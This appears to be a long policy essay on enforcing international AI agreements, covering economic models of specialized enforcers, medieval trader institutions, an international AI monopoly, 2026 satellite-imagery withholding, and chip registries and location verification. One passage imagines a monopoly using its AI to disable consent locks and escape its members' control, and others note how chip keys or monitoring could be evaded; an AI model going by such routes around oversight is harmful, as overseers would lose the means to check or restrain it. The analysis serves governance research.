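| 0.5 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1.5 | 20.25 | 12.25 |

Ten producers with no enforcer could sustain a contribution of about 5.06. An effective enforcer can, on its own, sustain 20.25, the level that is best for the group as a whole. At any given level of contributions, the group's one-period boycott cuts what the enforcer is willing to spend on punishment by two-thirds. A weak enforcer loses little from this cut because its punishments had little effect anyway.

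A specialized enforcer can raise the group's total earnings while leaving each producer slightly worse off. When each unit spent does one unit of harm, the group earns 162 per period with an enforcer and about 152 without one. But each producer gets 15.0 instead of 15.2, while the enforcer, who contributes nothing, gets 27. Producers would have little reason to accept this unless they took turns as enforcer or recovered some of the enforcer's gains.

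In the group model, contributions benefit everyone or no one, so members can't exclude only the violator. Members of a real agreement may be able to, as states do with trade sanctions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find the same pattern in that case. The group should rely on the enforcer alone if punishment is effective enough, and otherwise combine enforcement with exclusion.

### Why specialists can win even when everyone sees everything

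In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, everyone has the same perfect information, so the specialized enforcer's advantage comes from how much harm it can do per unit of effort. They count the effort and risk of investigating, pursuing and catching violators as well as punishing them. They point out that even early societies had sophisticated instruments of torture, so the change has been in the effort and risk of the steps before punishment.

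The group should do without an enforcer that is too ineffective, meaning one that inflicts no more than (1 − δ) / (1 + δk) of harm per unit spent. This holds if contributions are below the level that would be best for the group. With δ = 0.25, the limit is 0.5 for a group of three, about 0.23 for a group of ten and about 0.03 for a group of 100, so an enforcer is easier to justify in a large group. This suggests that an agreement among hundreds of AI companies has more to gain from an inspectorate with powers to punish than an agreement among three states.

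An enforcer that can watch many groups at once also does more with the same effort, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this may be one reason modern societies rely on specialists. AI that lets one inspector cover a hundred sites should also favor specialists. That too is an inference, since Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not analyze other kinds of improvement in monitoring.

Specialized enforcers can keep their advantage when members have incomplete information. In one version of the game, members see only their own dealings and perhaps some of the others'. News that a violation went unpunished then spreads more slowly than news of the violation itself, because a witness has to see both the offense and the enforcer's failure to act. The enforcer still supports more cooperation than the threat to stop cooperating does alone, as long as punishment is effective enough or members are patient enough.

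A specialist also makes accidental collapse less likely. If everyone stops cooperating after any violation, one slip by one producer ends the agreement. With an enforcer, the agreement ends only if a producer slips and the enforcer then slips too. If each slips independently 1 percent of the time, a given producer's turn leads to collapse once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100. But these slips are real violations that witnesses see correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave false alarms for future work, so their results don't show how an enforcer would perform with the unreliable signals that did so much damage in the laboratory.

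### Who disciplines the enforcer

The group stops punishing producers but can still punish the enforcer by refusing to cooperate with anyone if the enforcer does not do its job. Within the game, members cannot overrule or dismiss the enforcer, but it is still far from a central ruler because it depends on what they contribute. The enforcer could benefit directly from their cooperation or from a tax on it.

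Members can threaten to stop cooperating if an enforcer fails to do the job, but they would all gain by starting again, and an enforcer who expects them to do so has less to fear. The threat also requires members to notice the failure and respond to it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider a hierarchy in which senior enforcers punish junior ones, so that cooperation need not collapse whenever a police officer neglects a case, though only the public can discipline the enforcers at the top.

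The paper mostly treats misconduct as a failure to punish. Only a short passage considers that an enforcer may instead use its power to rob the people it is supposed to protect. If members can see robbery as easily as they can see a failure to punish, the same threat will deter both. That condition is hard to meet, because members will probably notice if an agency openly seizes a company's data center but may never learn that it has sold the company's secrets. The automatic punisher in the laboratory could not misbehave in this way.

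What would happen if automation freed an enforcer from needing the group's cooperation? Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not analyze this, so what follows is an inference from their equations. Suppose that only a share s of the enforcer's benefits comes from the members, and that one act of abuse would bring it a gain of e. If abuse leads everyone to stop contributing, the enforcer will refrain only if

e ≤ sδkf(x) / (1 − δ)

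In the ten-member example with a contribution of 9, an enforcer that depends entirely on the members will turn down any gain below 9. One that depends on them for a tenth of its benefits will turn down only gains below 0.9. If the enforcer does not depend on the members at all, the group's threat does not deter abuse.

If punishment still takes a lot of resources, an independent enforcer also has little reason to punish violators, so it may stop doing its job. Automation could remove that limit by making punishment take almost no resources. The enforcer could then keep punishing whomever it liked without anyone's support. Easy punishment is good for the group as long as the enforcer needs its members, but an enforcer that doesn't need them can use it to rule them. An AI inspectorate would still need members if it relied on them for its budget, staff and access to their data centers, but it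 might not if it had its own income and automated workforce.

### The Maghribi and Genoese traders

In *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories*, a chapter of *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (2006), the economic historian Avner Greif contrasts enforcement by a community with enforcement by courts. He compares the Maghribis, Jewish traders who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, with the traders of twelfth-century Genoa. Both groups relied on overseas agents who could easily steal the goods they handled.

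A merchant could keep an agent honest by paying him more than he could earn elsewhere and firing him if he cheated. How much more the merchant had to pay depended on the agent's prospects after being fired. In Greif's account, the Maghribis shared news of one another's conduct and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a fellow member. An agent who cheated would lose all future work in the group, so a fairly low wage was enough to keep agents honest. Genoese merchants kept their business secret and did not punish people for cheating others. A Genoese agent could steal a cargo and use the proceeds to set himself up as a merchant. A wage high enough to prevent this would have exceeded the merchant's whole profit, so Genoese merchants needed a legal system to limit theft.

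The two groups also organized their trade differently. Of 119 Maghribi traders who appear more than once in a set of letters, almost 70 percent acted as both merchants and agents, compared with only 21 percent of 190 Genoese trading families in a notary's records. A Maghribi trader who filled both roles had something to lose, because if he cheated as an agent, he could no longer count on the community to protect him from his own agents.

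When a ruler of Sicily mistreated some Maghribi traders around 1050, one of them wrote from Palermo to a colleague in old Cairo, asking him to make sure their friends sent no goods to Sicily. The traders went to Tunisia instead, and a year later the ruler abolished the tax they objected to. Genoa also imposed embargoes, but its authorities could prosecute any Genoese merchant found in a forbidden port.

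Genoa's courts did not require an all-powerful ruler, and the city had none when its people founded it. From 1194 it had much of its law administered by a podestà, an outsider hired to govern, usually for one year. He was a specialist who could use force, but the city could replace him. At the end of his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors reviewed his conduct, and then leave.

Courts were expensive to run, while the Maghribis' informal sanctions were cheap but worked only inside the group. A Maghribi merchant who hired an outsider could not be sure that the outsider's community would punish him for cheating. Greif finds that Maghribis avoided hiring other Jewish traders even when doing so looked very profitable. Genoese merchants in the notary's records entrusted at least 18 percent of the money they sent abroad through agents to non-Genoese. This fits the idea that specialized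 enforcement helps most when people deal with strangers. But Greif warns that the historical records are not enough to test which system was more efficient overall.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reject Avner Greif's account of the Maghribi traders. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), they argued that the traders used formal legal mechanisms and went into business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows that the kind of coalition he describes existed. According to Organizations and Markets' *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?* (2008), they also argued that messages traveled too slowly and unreliably for group sanctions to work.

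Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had never denied that the Maghribis used courts, and that his concern was how far courts kept agents honest. He counted only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts in all the secondary sources his critics cited, and no actual dispute in a Muslim court. The two sides also disagree about a word in a letter from Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem who complained that people were shunning him over a rumor that he had embezzled money. Edwards and Ogilvie pointed out that a translation of the letter places the accusation in a "court". Greif answered that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered.

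Greif's position and that of Edwards and Ogilvie have moved closer together. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. By 2012, according to Greif in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, they held that the evidence was too thin to show how important the courts were. Both sides agree that the Maghribis used courts as well as reputation, so the contrast with Genoa is at most one of degree and is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it. The argument about slow messages is also weaker today, when every member of an agreement could receive the same satellite image within hours.

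### What it costs to watch everyone

A single watcher is also cheaper than many. Suppose, for illustration, that ten members have an agreement, each watcher needs equipment costing 100, and following one party costs a further 10. If every member watches the other nine, the total is 10 × (100 + 90) = 1,900. One overseer who watches all ten costs 100 + 100 = 200. If AI reduces the cost of following one party from 10 to 0.1, the totals fall to 1,009 for the group and 101 for the overseer.

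| Who watches | Cost at 10 per party | Cost at 0.1 per party |
|---|---|---|
| Every member watches the other nine | 1,900 | 1,009 |
| Three members each watch the other nine | 570 | about 303 |
| One overseer watches all ten | 200 | 101 |
| One operator keeps a record that all ten can read | 200 | 101 |

Cheaper analysis does not reduce the group's cost relative to the overseer's. Mutual watching costs 9.5 times as much as using an overseer before the change and about 10 times as much after it. With ten members, the ratio stays between 9 and 10 however much either cost falls, because the members repeat the same work.

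But a group gains from mutual watching whenever it costs less than the agreement is worth. If the agreement is worth 150 to each member, mutual watching loses money at 190 each but is worthwhile at 101. A fall in the cost of monitoring can therefore make distributed enforcement worthwhile for the first time, even though an overseer still costs much less.

The shared record costs as little as the overseer and leaves punishment to the members. But one operator decides what goes into it, which may give that operator power over everyone who relies on it. Having three members watch costs about three times as much, but gives every member at least two independent watchers. States with a great deal at stake may find the extra cost well worth it to avoid having to trust a single operator.

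### The case for an international monopoly

States could allow only one AI developer instead of watching many. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) consider this option in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, which classifies ways of governing AI by who mainly enforces the rules and at what stage the enforcers step in.

| Stage | Professions and companies | States | International bodies |
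|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Research guidelines, backed by ostracism | Limits that states impose at home and press others to adopt | An agency that monitors development and ensures compliance |
| Spread | Publication norms | Non-proliferation, for example through export controls | International monopoly |
| Use | Voluntary standards | National standards | International regulation |

They expect professional norms and national standards to fail when AI offers a large military advantage, and they see four possibilities then. A few powers could keep the technology to themselves and agree on how to use it, as they have with nuclear weapons. States could accept verified limits on development, enforced by one another or by an agency. One international body could hold all the most advanced AI. Or one country or company could get so far ahead that it dominated the rest, which would come close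 to central rule.

Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than verified limits. Under verified limits, states and companies keep their powerful computers, so inspectors have to find out what those computers are doing. They might need to supervise the training of an AI system closely to tell whether it was allowed. Under a monopoly, only the monopolist may have that much computing power, so inspectors would mainly need to know where the chips are.

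A simple ban on large computing clusters is also easier to check than a rule that allows some uses and forbids others. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 US government plan, made a similar argument about nuclear technology. It concluded that inspection alone offered no prospect of security and proposed that an international body control all uranium and thorium, including the mines.

A monopoly might also deter rivals without punishing anyone. If the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, for example, they might get so far ahead that even other great powers saw no point in competing. Limits, by contrast, could hold all states at about the same level, leaving each close to a breakthrough and tempted to cheat.

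These reasons suggest that a monopoly would need less intrusion, but it would still need some. It would probably have to control the supply of advanced chips and track where they went. It would also have to keep up with more efficient software. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research on computer vision that found the computing power needed to train a model halved every six months. At that rate, a project that needs 64,000 chips today would need 1,000 in three years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. If even modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, staying ahead would not be enough, and the monopoly would need some form of global verification.

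### What states would give up

Under a monopoly, states would hand one organization part of the responsibility for their own security. A state or group of states might capture the organization and exclude others from its benefits, which poorer countries would have particular reason to worry about. The organization might also seize power for itself, though Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it might lack the physical means to dominate anyone, much as a scientific agency that understood nuclear weapons would have no missiles to deliver them.

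They also propose two ways for states to keep some control. A technical lock could prevent anyone from training a new system unless all the major powers consented. The organization could also put its data centers where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. Both measures would keep the monopoly dependent on its members, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcer is.

That dependence might not last. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that cooperation between states usually relies on the threat of later retaliation. They add that a single breach involving sufficiently powerful AI might make retaliation impossible. They have in mind a state that breaks an agreement, but the same could be true of the monopoly. If it could use its AI to disable the lock and defend its data centers, the members' threats would no longer restrain it. A monopoly on advanced AI could begin as a specialized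 enforcer and become a central ruler, though this is again an inference from two separate arguments.

### How far cheaper verification weakens the case

The claim that a monopoly needs less intrusion depends on how much inspectors must learn to check a limit. A great power will refuse even a cheap inspection if it exposes military secrets. The claim is weaker if inspectors can confirm that a computer is following the rules without learning anything else, as in the agreed tests on private data that Harack proposes. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that cryptography might make this possible, but they argue that rivals will trust such a system only if they can examine how it works, which may show them how to sabotage it.

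Even perfect privacy would leave other problems. Inspectors would have to catch a violation early enough for the other states to stop it before it changed the balance of power. A great power might still refuse inspection. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing an important military technology for which they had no substitute. Limits might also keep rivals close in capability and tempted to race.

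Better tracking of chips would make verified limits easier, but it would also help a monopoly, which has to make sure that nobody else is building large computing clusters. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not recommend either arrangement. They consider a non-proliferation club the most feasible option because it has the strongest precedent and would not require the leading powers to submit to invasive inspection. But they think it would be inadequate if competition within the club kept pushing members to take dangerous risks. In that case, private and reliable verification would remove one of the main reasons for preferring a monopoly, and the risk of creating a body that nobody could overrule would count more heavily against it.

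## Satellite monitoring and who can withhold the images

Verified limits on AI and an international AI monopoly would both require finding the world's large computing clusters. Satellites are an obvious place to start because a state can photograph another's territory from orbit without its permission. For decades only the superpowers could do this well, but small states, newspapers and individual researchers can now buy the images. This makes satellite monitoring probably the strongest case for many independent watchers. However, many of these buyers lost access to images in 2026 because of a request from one government.

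### From an image to a conclusion

An operator first has to point a satellite at a place, which the industry calls tasking. Some fleets are so large that customers can often skip this step. Planet Labs, a company in San Francisco, operates more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Software or a person then compares the new image with older ones of the same place. If something has changed, an analyst works out what it is, and someone decides whether to publish the finding.

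Satellite images can be available very soon after they are taken. *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* (Werner, 2026) describes a sales event in January at which a satellite owned by the company Vantor photographed the venue. The 30-centimeter-resolution image was online 13 minutes later. Images are also fairly cheap. The European company Airbus charges a few hundred dollars for a high-resolution one. At $300 each, monthly images of 100 suspected sites would cost $360,000 a year, which most states could afford.

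AI mainly reduces the work of comparing images. People could not inspect a new picture of most of the planet every day, but software can pick out the places that look different from earlier images. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, reports that Space42, a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), says its AI platform turns raw satellite data into usable intelligence within minutes, though this claim does not cover accuracy.

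Even accurate software needs people to check its alerts. Suppose it scans 10,000 industrial sites, ten of which are undeclared data centers, and catches 90 percent of those with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It will flag nine of the data centers and about 100 innocent sites. Analysts then have about 109 sites to check instead of 10,000, but more than nine in ten alerts are wrong, so a group that punished on the alert alone would mostly punish the innocent.

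Detection and confirmation can also require different images. The radar satellite Sentinel-1 can image the ground at night and through clouds, and the European Union's Copernicus program releases its data for free. The investigative group Bellingcat used these data to map likely damage across Iran and the Gulf. Such data can reveal large changes over a wide area but lack the detail of the best commercial pictures. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) describes a 2023 tool for tracking destruction in Gaza that combined European images with sharper American ones. Without the sharper images, researchers have trouble telling what kind of building was destroyed or which weapon destroyed it. Whoever controls the sharpest images can therefore obstruct confirmation even when everyone has the data needed for detection.

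### What a data center looks like from above

How much an image reveals depends on what the watcher is looking for. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's distinction between weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and weapons that are not. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look unlike most civilian structures. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold many legitimate trade secrets. According to Daley, this difference helps explain why the treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing international verification system, although disputes over export controls and commercial secrecy also played a part.

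AI data centers are harder to monitor by satellite than silos but easier than fermenters. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs a large industrial site with a lot of power and cooling. Analysts can watch the building go up, count the cooling units and look for new substations or generators.

Analysts can also roughly estimate a data center's capacity from its cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A hypothetical site with 100 cooling units, each able to remove 1 megawatt of heat, can't run much more than 100 megawatts of equipment for long. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the supporting equipment, the site could run about 50,000 chips. The estimate could be far off if the site has spare cooling units or the building isn't full yet, and analysts also have to guess which chips are inside.

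Images cannot show whether a cluster's chips are running permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis or military programs. Daley considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any AI training run (the process in which a system learns from data) above a certain size. A satellite could show that a suitable data center exists, but checking the run would require evidence from the chips or their operators. A developer could also split one large run among several sites. Some newer systems gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, which involves no new training run to declare. Satellites are therefore better suited to checking a ban on large clusters than a limit on training.

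Remote monitoring intrudes less than inspectors do, but it can still reveal secrets. Daley warns that analysts could combine satellite images with data on power use, hiring and supply chains to work out how quickly a rival could mobilize its computing power. A state that fears this may share less of its other data. That would leave more doubt about whether it is complying, and its rivals may respond by demanding more intrusive checks. AI analysis that is better at finding violations could therefore also make an agreement harder to reach.

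### How small states and journalists got access

Arms control treaties have long relied on national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. States without them had to trust those that had them. Commercial companies began to change this in the 1990s, but at first there were very few of them. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, only one commercial satellite could photograph the country in high resolution. The US government bought exclusive rights to that satellite's images, according to KeepTrack, a blog about satellites.

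Buying up one satellite's images would achieve much less now. Pakistan launched five imaging satellites in the 16 months to April 2026. Space42 has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimeters, finer than that of any satellite Turkey operates. Customers without satellites can buy images from American, European or Asian companies and use Copernicus for free.

At the start of the war between the United States and Iran, news organizations used satellite images to report on attacks independently of the Pentagon. On March 2, 2026, two days into the American and Israeli air campaign, CNN published a picture of a smoking operations center in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had just killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the strike. Other news organizations used images to show that the United States had probably carried out an attack on an elementary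 school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed 175 people. The Pentagon initially disputed this.

Published images can serve as the shared record that a group needs. Nobody in these cases had to rely on the American or the Iranian account. Journalists made some claims harder to sustain, but they could not punish either government, so these cases support distributed monitoring without showing that distributed punishment will follow. The watchers were also less independent than they looked, because many got their images from Planet.

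### What companies withheld in 2026

On March 6, Planet put a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it extended the hold to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reported that the company wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to attack the United States and its allies.

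On April 4, Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the conflict region. According to the company's email, the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so voluntarily (Shakil, 2026, Reuters). Planet backdated the hold to about March 9 and offered to release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Vantor also limited access but denied that anyone had told it to. Its spokesperson, Tomi Maxted, said in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* that the company decides independently when to impose such controls. Earlier in the war, Vantor had released some high-resolution images to the media at large, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, but it stopped those releases too in March. Four smaller American providers did not answer Columbia Journalism Review's questions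 about their policies.

Planet had restored at least some of its Middle East imagery by July 5, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). The United States resumed its attacks on Iran on July 7. It is unclear how much imagery Planet restored or for how long. In November, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), a New York Times video, described a blackout lasting much of the year. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on November 30 that Planet had limited the distribution of its images at Washington's request, and that the limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. Planet still released some images, including one of a Saudi airport taken on September 18.

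The US government could in theory have ordered companies to withhold images. Every American operator needs a federal license, which lets the government block images on national security grounds, a power known as "shutter control". The government has never formally used it. Under rules updated in 2020, any restriction must cover the smallest area and last for the shortest time necessary. Those limits presumably don't apply when a company agrees to a request, so the government may have obtained broader or longer restrictions by asking than it could have ordered.

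Companies also have a commercial reason to agree. Ollie Ballinger, the researcher who presents the New York Times video, notes that the US government is their biggest customer. Planet's defense and intelligence business grew by more than 50 percent in 2025. The government may soon have firmer control. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government.

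### Whether security required it

Officials feared that Iran would use commercial images to target American forces, a reasonable worry since a recent picture can show where ships, aircraft or supplies are. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, agreed that companies should not help an adversary choose targets. But he thought a two-week delay had already solved that problem, and he suspected the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing discoveries about the war.

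Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Iran has its own satellite data, and several news organizations reported that it also received targeting data from Russia and images from China. The US government may have had secret evidence of a greater danger, but the agencies responsible either declined to comment or did not respond. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the restrictions improved safety.

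How much a delay in releasing images matters depends on what people want to check. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, thinks independent images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing over what happened. Large data centers take months to build, so a two-week delay would barely hinder monitoring of a limit on their size, but an indefinite hold could hide most of the construction. States could perhaps agree in advance to allow short delays during wars and rule out longer ones, though nobody could enforce that agreement against a company that withheld its images voluntarily.

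### Ukraine's lost access in 2025

The United States had already shown in 2025 that it could cut off a single user, when it temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to a platform of unclassified satellite images that the US government had bought from commercial companies. The suspension came after President Donald Trump decided to pause aid and intelligence for Ukraine.

In 2026, Planet withheld images of one region from its customers generally, and the stated reason was that an enemy might use them. In 2025, the US government withheld images from Ukraine, which was at war and depended on American help. The government didn't have to make the images secret, because it had bought them and could decide who used them. The Ukrainian case is closer to the danger of central rule, in which the operator of a monitoring system can reward or punish the states that rely on it. But Ukraine was receiving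 the images as aid, and a paying customer with a contract might have been harder to cut off.

States that rely on satellite images may also want to restrict them. In May 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with several satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because it feared that Russia would exploit them. An AI treaty could face the same conflict if a member wanted images of everyone's data centers except its own.

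### Whether other suppliers can fill the gap

If American companies stop selling images, customers can buy them elsewhere. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il describes as the head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that China could easily supply images of the same areas. In May 2026, SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026) reported that European companies were winning business from energy traders, insurers, shipping firms and news organizations. The European companies could not fully match the near-real-time service of the larger American operators, according to ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026).

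Journalists also got around the blackout. The Washington Post obtained 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published, and checked 109 of them against free images from Copernicus. Using these and older Planet images, it identified 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged.

This was an impressive substitute, but much of it came from one of the governments at war. Checking a picture can expose a fake but not what the supplier left out. The reporters found ten damaged structures in the older Planet images that did not appear in the Iranian ones. With newer Planet images, they could have analyzed the damage more precisely and been fully confident that the pictures were genuine.

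The free European images were also open to American influence. On May 26 the United States asked the EU to delay some of them. In the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), dated July 13, member governments agreed to hold back Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data over part of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reported that they wanted to stop anyone from using the data to threaten the interests of the EU or its allies. For most of 2023, Copernicus had published Sentinel-1 images within three hours on average, according to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*.

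The European Commission set no end date and said only that the delay would last as long as necessary. Then, on July 29, the Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the decision's publication null and void. The correction gave no reason and did not specify whether the delay was over.

Having several suppliers protects customers only if the suppliers decide independently. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 20 percent chance of withholding images in a crisis. If they decide independently, all three will withhold images less than 1 percent of the time. If they all follow the same government's lead, the chance is 20 percent, the same as with one supplier. The United States can also pressure companies in countries that are not its allies. In May it imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images to Iran.

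A state can buy its own satellites instead, and the Gulf states are an early test. Kelevitch argues that they have exchanged one dependence for another. The UAE decides where Space42's satellites point, and nobody in Washington can turn them off, but Space42 built them with the Finnish company Iceye. Saudi Arabia signed a defense agreement in August with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which have military imaging satellites. But European manufacturers built Turkey's sharpest optical satellite, and Chinese rockets launched all of Pakistan's satellites.

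Kelevitch cites the EU's delay as a sign that Finland might one day restrict the UAE. But the EU delayed images from its own satellites, which is weak evidence about what Finland would do to satellites it had helped another country build. Depending on a foreign manufacturer for the next satellite also seems much safer than depending on a foreign government for current images. Still, having many satellites in a region doesn't mean every country there can use them. Saudi Arabia's neighbor, the UAE, has excellent radar satellites, but the political rivalry between the two countries kept the UAE out of the August agreement.

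Germany's interior ministry took a different route in September 2026, awarding Planet's German subsidiary a contract for dedicated satellite capacity. The deal gives Germany exclusive use of very high-resolution tasking, and a German mapping agency distributes the images to the country's civil authorities (Planet Labs, *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract*, 2026). The software and data will be hosted on European cloud servers. A week later, Planet opened a factory in Berlin that it says will be able to scale up to 60 satellites a year. Planet presented the factory as a way for Europe to gain its own satellite capacity (Planet Labs, *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin*, 2026).

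Germany will no longer have to compete with other customers for time on those satellites, and European servers should make it harder for someone abroad to cut off the images already stored there. But the supplier is a subsidiary of the American company that agreed to Washington's request in April. The announcement does not settle whether US licensing rules would apply to the dedicated satellites, or what the subsidiary would do if Washington asked it to withhold images a German ministry had ordered. Journalists, researchers and smaller states will benefit only if Germany shares the images, because the contract serves German authorities.

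## Chip tracking and remote disabling

Tracking chips can fill some of the gaps that satellite images leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, partly because advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain that is fairly easy to monitor. But the technology that lets outsiders check a chip could also let them disable it.

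### Following a chip from the factory

A registry gives each advanced chip an identity number and records who has it, from manufacture to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to how inspectors account for nuclear material.

The seriousness of a gap in the registry depends on how much computing the missing chips could do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Suppose a registry lists 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and 3,000 are missing. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the missing chips could reach that limit in about ten days. Some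 of them may have broken and been scrapped, so the registry also needs proof that scrapped chips were destroyed.

The treaty would require any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about five years to reach the treaty's upper limit on operations. But they would pass 10²² operations, the threshold above which a run needs approval, in only 18 days, so some runs that need approval could still go undetected.

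Inspectors could start now by counting chips and installing security cameras, but a state would have to let them in. Reports sent by the chips themselves are less intrusive. Many modern AI chips contain a private key, a secret number unique to that chip. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a message with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it. Attestation fails if someone extracts the private key, because another device can then sign messages as that chip from anywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this the main security problem for remote location reports.

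### Locating a chip by signal delay

GPS is a poor way to locate chips. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, its signals are too easy to fake and often can't get through a data center's walls. The alternative is to time a message. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so

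distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a company says that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 3 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 450 kilometers of the landmark, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, China, about 2,600 kilometers away, unless someone has stolen its key. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, and in practice at least 26, because light travels about a third slower in optical fiber.

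Each additional landmark adds a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this method to reject any claimed location outside the overlap.

A slow reply proves much less. If the Singapore server waits 30 milliseconds for a reply, the chip may be in Shenzhen, or in Johor behind a congested network. The test can show that an honest owner has complied, but a slow reply alone can't prove smuggling, and treating every one as a violation would produce many false alarms. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply helps. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes using past delays to estimate the most likely location, which gives a smaller area but doesn't prove that the chip is inside it.

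Location estimates are still rough. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a US bill on chip tracking, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles and says this is enough to identify the country almost perfectly. The best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to a Georgetown University research center cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Parts of Johor are closer to Singapore than that, so the method can't reliably show whether a chip is in Malaysia or Singapore. It is better at showing that a chip has not traveled thousands of kilometers.

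*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a location system with several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. At that price, many states could afford their own network. But a chip replies only to servers that its software accepts, so whoever controls the software decides who can check the chip's location.

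A chip could also find its own location and reveal only whether it is in an allowed area, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests. A state might accept that more readily than a map of all its data centers.

### Checking what the chips compute

A chip can be in the right place and still be used to violate a treaty. One way to check its use is to account for its time. A data center declares all its work, and inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust to see whether the results match. They then check whether the time not accounted for by the declared work is enough for a violation.

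For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 7 million of them, the other 200,000 could supply about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, less than a third of the MIRI treaty's limit. But a developer with that many unconfirmed chip-hours every month could pass the limit in the fourth month, so inspectors have to add up the unconfirmed hours across months.

Power meters can help show whether the declared work matches the total power used, but they are less useful for identifying what that work is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that telling training from other uses by power consumption would probably be hard if a state tried to disguise it, though it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

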